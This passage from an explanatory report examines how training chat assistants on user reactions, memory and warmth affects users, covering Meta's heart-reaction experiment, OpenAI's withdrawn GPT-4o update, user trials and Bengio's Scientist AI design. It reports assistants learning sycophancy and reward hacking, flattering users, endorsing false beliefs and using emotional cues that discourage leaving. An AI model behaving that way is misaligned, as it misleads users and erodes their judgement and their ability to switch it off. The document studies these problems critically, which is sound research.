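In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta ran a related experiment on real users of the company's chatbot. They used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can add to a reply, partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week. They trained one model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions to train three versions of a chatbot, each with a different weight on this signal. All three were also trained to be helpful and safe.

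| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | None | None | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often gave a heart at the end of a conversation. Past messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as average to have one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The aggressive version sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

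The 28% increase was small in absolute terms, with hearts going from about 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. Han and colleagues didn't measure whether the chatbot changed users' beliefs or wants, or left them worse off, so the result isn't evidence of manipulation like that in the simulated experiments. It does show that training on real users' reactions can make a chatbot's replies better at getting those reactions but less useful.

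The repeated goodbyes were easy to spot because they were absurd. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, which is much harder to call a fault. Han and colleagues say that manual inspection and a tone classifier could not show them everything that had changed.

Later developers have been warier of such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes repeatedly improving chat models in a live product, concludes that models predicting users' reactions are unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning. One reason is that thumbs-up clicks tend to come at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Another is that users often rate the final answer but not a clarifying question, so training on clicks favours long answers over questions. An assistant that starts by asking the person with the job offer what matters most to them may earn fewer clicks.

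The developers still used the predicted reactions as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies, which weakens the selection for users' reactions but doesn't end it. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour over different periods instead of a single reaction. Developers can then see which behaviour a model is exploiting and, if they recognise this as a problem, penalise it.

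### How strongly ratings favour agreement

Training on ratings does not always make a model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. In an idealised version of this training, the new probability of answer y to prompt x is

$$\pi_{\beta}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where π_base is the model before training, r is the learned reward and β is the strength of the training. High-reward answers become more common and low-reward answers rarer. If β is small, the model will agree with a user's mistake more often when agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Training has almost no effect if the original model nearly always corrects the mistake, because there are then hardly any agreeing answers to make more common.

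Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. Selecting more strictly for high reward made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

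Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the problem is worse when the person who asks a question also rates the answers. An independent rater may notice the asker's mistake, but an asker who believes it will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. If they are right, version C, which learns from its own users' ratings, should be more sycophantic than an assistant trained on independent raters' judgements.

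Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, in three collections of human judgements, people preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one by margins of 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where the user deserved agreement. But when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, people in Chatbot Arena, an open platform where real users vote, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. For the same kind of claims in Community Alignment, which collected judgements from annotators in five countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

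This fits the conjecture, but the collections also differ in their questions, participants and instructions, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on them. Their results are still evidence against the idea that people always reward flattery. Developers can reduce the problem by choosing whom they ask and how they ask.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how users' reactions can influence a product even outside training. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published shortly after the withdrawal, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

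According to OpenAI's fuller account, the update did well on most internal tests before the launch, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The company relied on the users' response and released the update.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

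Users' reactions therefore counted in the update's favour twice, first as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training and again when OpenAI decided to release it. The release decision resembles the outer procedure in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, because OpenAI selected a model by how users responded. It would still have selected that way if it had removed the ratings from training.

OpenAI didn't report whether the model treated vulnerable users differently. The company had seen stored memories worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that they generally did.

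OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people later regret, but Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests that it could also reward a model for gradually changing what people want. OpenAI also committed to letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. This is more promising because it adds a check that doesn't depend on users' approval.

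### Which of Karnofsky's conditions fail

Version C only produces text, but it fails two of Karnofsky's four conditions for a tool: that its data be fixed, and that its display not be optimised for its effect on the reader. Meta's experiment illustrates the second failure. Replies stayed about the same length but became warmer in tone because users gave hearts to warm replies.

The system still meets the condition that planning can be separated from acting, because developers can cut it off from every outside program. But this offers less protection than Karnofsky expected, because when training rewards users' reactions, showing a reply is itself the action that gets rewarded. In the simulated task about risky choices, the users took the harmful actions rather than the model, and the model's ratings rose.

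Whether the system has a standing goal is still disputed. A model can learn that warm goodbyes are the usual reply without representing heart reactions or approval. The system qualifies as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' causal test only when the training process is included, so an inspector would learn more from records of which signals the company used in training and in choosing what to release than from the released model alone.

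Some designers of non-agentic AI would exclude users' reactions from training. That would discard useful information because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A developer could instead use ratings only to find conversations worth examining, then have the answers judged by graders who don't know how the user reacted. Users' complaints would still help developers find mistakes, but training wouldn't reward a reply merely for pleasing someone.

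## What emotionally adaptive systems do to the people who use them

Williams and colleagues used simulated users, which could reward harmful advice but couldn't show how it affects people's lives. To learn how an emotionally engaging assistant affects its users, researchers have to observe real people using one, preferably for weeks.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials with 3,534 British adults. The researchers varied how strongly the language model Llama-3.1-70B behaved as if it were seeking a relationship with the user. Its replies ranged from cold and formal at one extreme to jokes, expressions of emotion, claims to experiences of its own and personal interest in the user at the other.

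They controlled this with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's activations partway through its calculation:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\lambda v.$$

Here x is the activations at one layer, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. To find v, the researchers collected about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more likely. The trials used five doses between −1 and +1. The researchers used a vector instead of a simpler written instruction to be friendly because users can get a model to stop following an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different manner mid-conversation, the steered model barely changed, while models following written instructions shifted by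 about four points on a ten-point scale.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, a type of topic and a memory condition. Half the participants discussed personal matters such as health, careers and relationships, and half debated UK policy. For half of all participants, another model summarised each conversation, including the person's preferences and emotions and any advice the AI had given. The steered model received these summaries in later sessions, which made it much like version B of the job-advice assistant. Without the summaries, it was closer to version A. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

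The table shows results from the four-week trial in points on 100-point scales. "Warmer" means the two positive doses, and "colder" means the two negative ones.

| How people saw the AI | Warmer versus colder | Memory versus none | Personal topics versus policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Likeable | +5.4 | No significant difference | +2.1 |
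| Helpful | No significant difference | No significant difference | −4.3 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +3.0 | +5.7 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +4.5 | +5.4 |

People liked moderately warm models better than the coldest or warmest ones. In the first session, they rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because they had come to like the colder models more.

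Memory made no difference to how appealing people found the model, although they noticed when it had memory. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, people whose model had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for people whose model did not. Even among models without memory, people rated the warmer ones 13 points higher on this question. Kirk and colleagues suggest that warmth may create an illusion of being known.

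Attachment changed differently from appeal. People with warmer models felt 10 points better understood and were 6 points sadder when a week's conversations ended. This sadness increased over the month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The feeling of being understood declined over the month. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish wanting something from liking it, and for about 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose while enjoyment fell. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warmer model instead of a colder one. They call the pattern "dependency", which is a strong word because they classified people only by whether each trend went up or down, however slightly.

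Neither the system's warmth nor its memory had a detectable effect over four weeks on people's emotional or social health, which the researchers measured with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated policy. They were no worse off than people who had only a single session, so the personal conversations may have done less good than the policy debates. The comparison with single-session participants is weak, however, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-session trial.

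The steering also made the model more sycophantic. In tests over a slightly wider range of doses than the trials used, sycophancy rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, so some of the effects may come from flattery. Participants discussed moral dilemmas and charitable donations with the model to test whether it could influence them, but Kirk and colleagues are reporting those results separately. The published results concern people's feelings about the AI and provide little evidence about the quality of their decisions.

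### Seeing a tool as a friend

On average, people still placed their AI nearer "tool" than "friend". But warmth shifted their ratings 14.5 points towards "friend", one of its largest effects in the trial. The shift appeared within the first week and then held steady.

All the versions were equally tools in the safety sense, since they could only write to the user. The change in perception could still affect how people use the systems' advice. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people accept advice more readily from those they feel emotionally close to.

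The steering was also the same for everybody at a given dose, with no user model and no updating based on how people responded. The trial's largest effects therefore came from a fixed manner. Memory, the only part that adapted to individuals from one conversation to the next, had small effects or none. Removing version B's memory but keeping its warmth might therefore change little. However, four weeks may be too short for memory to matter, and in this trial memory only informed the replies, which were not selected to keep a particular person attached.

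Ordinary products are already fairly warm. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking and found that it had increased. The median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.3, not far below the 0.5 at which attachment peaked. A third of participants in the main trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

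### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. Unlike in a trial, the researchers did not choose how the AI behaved or when people talked to it. To protect privacy, language models screened and graded the conversations, and the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar ones.

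They looked for three ways in which an assistant might disempower someone. Reality distortion leaves a person with false beliefs, as when the person with the job offer suspects their boss of plotting against them and the assistant agrees. Value judgement distortion replaces a person's own sense of what matters, as could happen if they asked whether it was selfish to put a career before a partner and simply adopted the answer. In action distortion, a person does something that doesn't reflect their values, such as sending their partner a message the assistant wrote that they would never have written themselves.

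A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly graded the potential for these outcomes. Severe potential was rare. It was most common for reality distortion, at 0.076% of conversations, and was above one in 10,000 for each of the other two. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

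When moderate cases are included, the rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% for both health and society. It was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use. The assistant rarely invented falsehoods. More often it validated what the user already believed, and the user came back with a more elaborate version of that belief.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, people had apparently adopted a false belief, and in some cases they had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. Most of them expressed no regret. In another 0.018%, people had acted against their own values, and some wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition".

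The ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a higher than average share of thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and to those in which people had apparently adopted a false belief. The share was well below average where people had acted against their values, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it. Ratings therefore seem to reflect only the mistakes that users recognise.

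A study like this cannot show that the assistant caused any of it. Somebody who believes their family is spying on them may have believed it for years, and might have found encouragement in an online forum if Claude had refused. Sharma and colleagues saw only single conversations, so they could not follow what people did next. Their count of actual harm is probably too low, since many people who regret taking advice never return to say so. A high rating also doesn't show that users preferred the distorting reply, because we don't know how the same users would have rated a better one. Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether this was due to changes in the models, the users or who left ratings.

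### Flattering advice and people's decisions

Experiments can establish causes. The best-known experiments on flattering advice are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, March 2026). In the most realistic one, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. One version of the AI endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved.

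After talking with the endorsing version, people felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They trusted the endorsing AI more and were more likely to want to use it again. Some participants described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

In another experiment, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a reply that supposedly came from either an AI or a person. They trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Making the tone friendlier or more mechanical did not change its influence either. A label reminding users that they are talking to an AI is therefore unlikely to protect their judgement.

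These experiments compared an AI that endorses with an AI that disapproves and had no group without advice, so the disapproving AI may have made people more contrite while the endorsing one left them unchanged. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. They measured what people intended to do but did not check whether they later apologised.

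Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the missing comparison and got a more reassuring result. They asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest, how much money to share with a stranger and what to forecast for the stock market. Each person first said which way they were leaning. Before making a final choice, some talked with an ordinary chatbot, some talked with a more sycophantic one and some didn't talk with a chatbot at all.

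The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet it moved people away from that leaning, and the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. People also became slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, but it did not leave people further apart than having no chat.

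The two sets of findings are compatible because a flattering adviser can be worse than a blunt one but still better than none, if it mentions a few things the person had not considered. The findings also concern different kinds of decisions. A person choosing investments has little pride at stake, and a chatbot can supply facts about risk that settle much of the question. In a quarrel, the chatbot gets only one side of the story and has few facts to add. The job offer involves both kinds of question, since the rent is a matter of fact and the partner's objections are not.

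Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks as they discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. None of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations. The sycophantic group were more willing to take a personal problem to friends and family than to the AI, but by a smaller margin than the neutral group. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. They became no more certain of their views than the neutral group, but they reported stronger intentions to act on the AI's advice.

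Ibrahim and colleagues ran a separate experiment on conflicts, with 1,099 participants, and found that one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. This suggests that part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the disapproving AI, though the two teams asked different questions.

A smaller result may matter more for tool AI. After one conversation with the sycophantic AI, people were more likely to feel they had talked their problem through enough, and they expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand. The person with the job offer might then not call the friend who remembers how miserable they were after the last move. The assistant would have weakened a second check on its advice, the friend's opinion, without making the person more gullible.

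It is less clear how much flattery people want. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic AI, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found that their participants considered the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and suggest that ordinary models may already flatter people about as much as people want. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) offers some support for this. In that study, people who discussed their opinions with an AI felt less respected by an objective version than by any other, and rated an ordinary version about the same as two designed to be sycophantic.

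### Socioaffective alignment and affective safety

To address these effects, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues propose socioaffective alignment, which means aligning a system with a person's goals while accounting for how the system and the person influence each other. Like Carroll and colleagues, they start from the problem that a system can change the standards by which its users judge it. They also explain the psychology of why people are so open to influence from something that seems social.

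The main danger Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues describe is "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to earn short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the person's long-term wellbeing. This can happen without the system or the user intending it. One example they give is emotional appeals that discourage people from leaving, and they point out that attachment alone can make a system hard to switch off. Users of companion apps have reported heartbreak after a content policy changed and grief when a service closed. Tool AI is supposed to be easy to stop using, but a tool may lose that property because of its users' feelings, even if it does nothing to resist being switched off.

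Designers pursuing socioaffective alignment face three conflicts within a single user. An assistant can serve what someone wants now or what will be good for them later. It can help them make a choice, but beyond some point its influence means the choice is no longer theirs. It can also relieve loneliness while making human company seem like too much work. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues connect these conflicts to the psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness, but offer no rule for resolving them.

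Ifländer and colleagues propose the broader idea of affective safety. They contrast it with work on goal-directed systems and argue that emotional harms arise even when a system is otherwise aligned. Their definition therefore covers systems that pursue no goal of their own. In the trials, a fixed vector was enough to make people sadder at parting, which is consistent with this view.

Ifländer and colleagues think socioaffective alignment concerns how a system should treat its users but doesn't settle which emotional effects should be prohibited. They also count harm to people who never use the system. If an assistant keeps assuring the person with the job offer that their partner is being unreasonable, some of the harm falls on the partner, who cannot rate the reply.

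In discussing affective safety, Ifländer and colleagues count an effect as harmful whether or not the person recognises it as harm. This makes sense for someone whose standards have shifted, but it means that an outsider has to decide which of another adult's feelings are damaged. They accept that researchers still lack good measures of lost autonomy. Some of their evidence comes from extreme cases. They cite an analysis of 391,000 messages in which chatbots were sycophantic more than 70% of the time, but all the users had already had bad experiences, so we can't use the figure to judge how ordinary conversations go.

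The two proposals also differ on the role of goals. Social reward hacking requires that a system's behaviour has earned some reward, usually in training, while affective safety requires only an effect on people. Even so, Ifländer and colleagues trace many of the harms to training that rewards engagement and agreement, so removing those rewards should help on either account. It would not remove every harm, because people can become attached to a system that nobody trained to attract them. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues recall that after Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple chatbot, in the 1960s, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

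### The case for emotional support

A patient listener that is always available could help someone who is awake at three in the morning with nobody to call, and a rule against emotional engagement would take that help away. Both papers led by Kirk acknowledge research in which people reported that AI companions eased their loneliness or even helped them through suicidal thoughts.

The experiments also produced evidence of benefits. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' studies said the sycophantic AI gave them more emotional support than the neutral one, and they felt better after talking to it. In the four-week trial, warmer models improved people's mood more than colder ones did, though the advantage faded. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more confident in their decisions, and this added confidence was partly justified on the tasks with correct answers.

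Feeling supported does not always lead to lasting benefits. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, it did not make people feel better understood by other humans. But these trials tested general-purpose models, and a system designed to support wellbeing might do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of one such system, a student app whose chatbot holds a short conversation and then introduces an exercise based on wellbeing research. The paper cites an earlier laboratory study that found short-term gains from structured conversations with a chatbot.

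Cheng and colleagues found that endorsement affected how much a reply distorted people's judgement, but a warm tone did not. An assistant could therefore comfort someone without endorsing a bad decision.

### When the user's judgement is the safeguard

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest safety case for tool AI relies on people to reject most bad advice before acting on it.

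According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found that after 20-minute conversations with an AI, people reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. The safety case therefore depends on P(F | B), the probability that people follow advice when it is bad. None of these studies measured it directly. Cheng and colleagues came closest, because they used imagined dilemmas in which an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong. An AI that endorsed the person was therefore giving bad advice by that community's standard, and its endorsement moved people towards accepting that advice.

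Several kinds of evidence that a developer might offer of safety are weaker than they look. High ratings don't show that users are catching mistakes, since Sharma and colleagues found above-average ratings where people seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Telling people that the adviser was an AI made them trust it less but didn't make them resist its advice. A developer also can't assume that users will ask a friend for a second opinion, because talking to the assistant may leave them feeling that they have already discussed the matter enough.

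A developer could test the safeguard more directly. It could give volunteers who had used the assistant for several weeks some deliberately flawed advice, on matters where a mistake would do little harm. If they followed it more often than new users did, long use would be weakening their judgement. Running the test with warm and neutral versions, with and without memory, would show which feature was responsible. The developer would also need a group without any AI, because people make bad decisions on their own.

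The results would probably differ by subject. A programmer can run bad code and see it fail, but someone who gets bad advice about a partner may end the relationship and never learn what would have happened otherwise. Relationships were also where Sharma and colleagues found the most potential for disempowerment, so evidence that users catch errors in code would not support the same safety case for personal advice.

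## Proposals for non-agentic AI and how much adaptation they allow

A safety case that relies on users to reject bad advice is weak if using the assistant changes how they judge advice. Two recent proposals try to build more of the safety into the system itself while keeping AI a tool. Scientist AI removes goals from the part of the system that holds the knowledge, while Anthony Aguirre's Tool AI limits which powers one system may combine. Both proposals mainly address the fear that AI will escape human control, so their implications for an assistant that remembers its user's hopes and fears have to be inferred.

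### Three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars", each of which comes in degrees. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot move, may be highly intelligent but has none. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal.

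They illustrate goal-directedness with a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. A classifier that simply learns to fit its observations has no preference, but it acquires a preference if its designers give one category twice the weight of another. Similarly, a language model that has only learned to predict human text isn't goal-directed, but reinforcement learning from human feedback typically makes it so. By this standard, ordinary post-training gives even version A of the job-advice assistant some goal-directedness, and version C gets more from its own users' ratings.

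Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals and affordances to cause the loss of control they fear, so removing any one of the three would deal with most of that risk. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, drops the goals and limits the affordances to reporting probabilities. Restricting both goals and affordances leaves some protection if one restriction fails.

Affordances are hard to limit in an assistant that people trust. Bengio and colleagues note that even an AI on an isolated computer has some affordances, because it can talk to its operators. If a user does most of what an assistant suggests, the assistant can in effect accept a job or end a relationship. Its emotional influence adds to its affordances even if no engineer has connected it to anything. For such an assistant, the design depends mostly on removing the goals.

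### A predictor that separates claims from facts

Bengio and a partly different team developed the design further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. At its centre is a predictor, which takes a context x and a statement y and returns a probability that y is true:

$$Q(y\mid x)\approx P(y\mid x,D).$$

D is a fixed dataset. P is the answer an ideal reasoner would give after considering every theory that could explain the data and giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit well. If two theories fit equally well and only one predicts that a move will end badly, the ideal reasoner averages the two predictions instead of choosing one. The team call a predictor honest, even if it is wrong, when its answers depend on the evidence and not on the effects those answers will have.

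Most training text records what people said, which is often false. Developers would therefore convert it into records of who said what, for example that the Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. This record is true even though the claim is false. They would reserve the plain form, "x is true", for measurements, proofs, program outputs and hypotheses whose truth the predictor has to estimate.

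During training, a second component, the explainer, proposes hidden facts that might account for each record. Whenever somebody claimed x, the explainer must include "x is true" among these proposed facts. The predictor therefore has to learn that people say x and also estimate whether x is true.

Suppose the person with the job offer writes that their partner is just jealous. An ordinary assistant may treat this as true. A system with this design would treat the message as evidence that the user said it, and assign a separate probability to the partner being jealous. The same should apply to the user's feelings, since "I'm thrilled about the offer" is evidence that the person is excited, but also that they want to sound excited. The team don't discuss user models, but this suggests that such a system could hold part of its user model as readable statements with probabilities, which would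 be easier to inspect than a chat model's activations. Storing beliefs this way might also prevent the memory failure that Bensal and colleagues found, in which a system stored a user's misconception and lost the assistant's objection to it.

Much of this is still a plan. The team specify what converting the text must achieve but give no algorithm for doing it. They also assume, with supporting arguments, that a predictor trained mostly on records of what people said will give good answers about what is true. They would train the predictor from scratch because existing language models have already learned to imitate people. For the short term, Bengio and colleagues suggested adapting existing models to check other systems, though this would give weaker assurances.

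### Training that ignores consequences

The predictor's training must be consequence-invariant, which means that no training signal depends on the effects of the predictor's deployed outputs. This requirement applies to the score that training improves, the rule for updating the predictor and the choice of which saved version to keep. A developer who trained several honest predictors and released the one that users liked best would violate the requirement.

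The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences. If someone asks how likely they are to be lonely after moving, training can penalise the predictor for a probability that the evidence doesn't support, but not for leading the person to move and end up lonely.

The team also express the idea as a symmetry. If the labels are swapped throughout between futures that the past and the predictor's starting assumptions don't distinguish, training should treat the relabelled predictor the same as the original. In one of their examples, a marker moves left or right at random, and the published forecast can shift the chance of moving right to anywhere between a quarter and three quarters. A predictor with this symmetry can't draw the marker from both sides towards a point on the right, because its mirror image would draw it towards a point on the left. But a predictor that always drew the marker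 back to the middle would be its own mirror image, so the symmetry doesn't rule it out.

The real-world protection this gives depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether queries can express them, and the team has not settled either question. A person's choice between moving and staying is rarely symmetrical, so for personal advice, the simpler rule of keeping consequences out of the training signals matters more.

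### The guardrail and the safety bound

An honest answer can still do harm, so the scaffold, the program code around the predictor, decides whether to release it. One of its checks is a guardrail. Designers name a harmful event H, and the predictor estimates how likely H is if the system releases answer q and if it says nothing:

$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\text{release }q)-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\text{say nothing}).$$

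Here c is the context, and logit p means log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. If Δ reaches a chosen threshold α, the system withholds the answer.

Someone has to define H, which the team call a very difficult normative question and do not resolve. The comparison also treats silence as the safe option, though they acknowledge that it sometimes isn't. If a user writes that they can't go on, for example, saying nothing may be the most harmful response.

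Since training never reaches the ideal answers exactly, the team ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous predictor. They define this as one that, even with the guardrail in place, raises the log-odds of H by more than an agreed limit. Their main theorem says that, at every stage of training,

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The predictors that training could start from can be sorted into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 100, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in ten million.

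Those two numbers are invented, and nobody can compute the real ones directly. Researchers could search a band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute a low estimate of R_shell, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. Proving the theorem takes only a few lines of algebra, so its value depends on the arguments that both numbers are small.

For C_bad, the argument is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards the dangerous predictors. For R_shell, it is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. The team imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail is meant to prevent severe harm to initially healthy users. Suppose that harming 100 users takes 100 wrongly approved replies each, and that one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 of them would be

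$$(10^{-2})^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}.$$

The team use this figure only to illustrate scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence seems especially doubtful for emotional harm. If one predictor in a hundred classed a conversation as harmless whenever the user was cheerful, it might wrongly approve nearly every reply to users who enjoyed being misled. That single error would produce thousands of mistakes, and the dangerous share could be close to one in a hundred.

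The team responds to this kind of worry by arguing that a systematic misreading would conflict with other evidence, so training would penalise it, and that few misreadings would happen to coincide with a particular harm. This is plausible where the data contradict the mistake. It is less reassuring for harms that people don't notice or report, because the data may contain little about them. Even the ideal reasoner might then underestimate the danger, and the team's theorem doesn't cover that possibility.

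It also doesn't cover smaller, isolated harms. A single overconfident forecast, without any coordination, could lead someone to turn down a good job. The team exclude such honest mistakes from their safety argument.

### Which adaptation the design permits

The team doesn't break its design down by type of adaptation, so the table combines the team's stated rules for the predictor with inferences about the scaffold.

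| Kind of adaptation | In the predictor | In the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| In-context adaptation | Allowed, since a query can describe the user and what they have said | Allowed under explicit, audited rules |
| Memory adaptation | Excluded, since the predictor keeps no memory between queries | Possible, since the scaffold could store notes and add them to later queries |
| Feedback training | Excluded | The scaffold could still choose replies by their predicted ratings unless its rules forbid it |

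Version A's use of the current conversation fits the design easily, because the predictor should give different probabilities to two people who ask the same question but describe different circumstances.

Version B is harder to classify. The predictor gives the same answer to the same query however often the user has used it, but a scaffold could add "the user said in March that their last move was lonely" to a query about the job. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn the system into an agent in the same way, by feeding its outputs and new observations back into later queries. The content of the notes matters because, if they record which replies kept the person talking, the scaffold could select replies for their effects even though the predictor had no goals.

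The design excludes version C's training, but the ratings could return by another route. Developers may add observations made after deployment to the data for a later predictor, as ordinary records. That predictor might learn, quite accurately, that people with this user's history click thumbs-up when they hear encouragement. It would have no stake in the clicks. A scaffold could then ask it to rate twenty draft replies and show the winner:

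$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r}\;Q(\text{thumbs-up}\mid r,\text{description of the user}).$$

The result would be targeted flattery from an honest predictor. The team require explicit, audited criteria for every choice the scaffold makes, and their examples of acceptable criteria don't include user approval. They leave the safety of agentic scaffolds to later work. Still, an auditor could find the line of code that maximises thumbs-up, while the same preference would be harder to find if training on ratings had spread it across billions of weights.

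The scaffold also has to turn probabilities into a conversation. The predictor might return 0.7 for "the user will be lonely in the first year", and something has to decide whether and how to tell a frightened person this. If the scaffold used a chat model trained on ratings for that job, the model could reintroduce flattery at the last step. Yudkowsky's objection that explaining is also choosing an action still applies. Scientist AI moves that choice out of the predictor and into a part of the system that people can inspect more easily.

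### A forecast that makes itself true

A forecast can influence a person's decision even if it is only a number. Suppose the person with the job offer is undecided, trusts the system, and asks it how likely they are to take the job. If the forecast is at least 0.5, they conclude that they must want the job and take it with probability 0.9. Otherwise, they take it with probability 0.1.

The team say a forecast q is consistent if it is still correct once the system has taken account of showing it:

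$$q=Q(\text{takes the job}\mid\text{the system shows }q).$$

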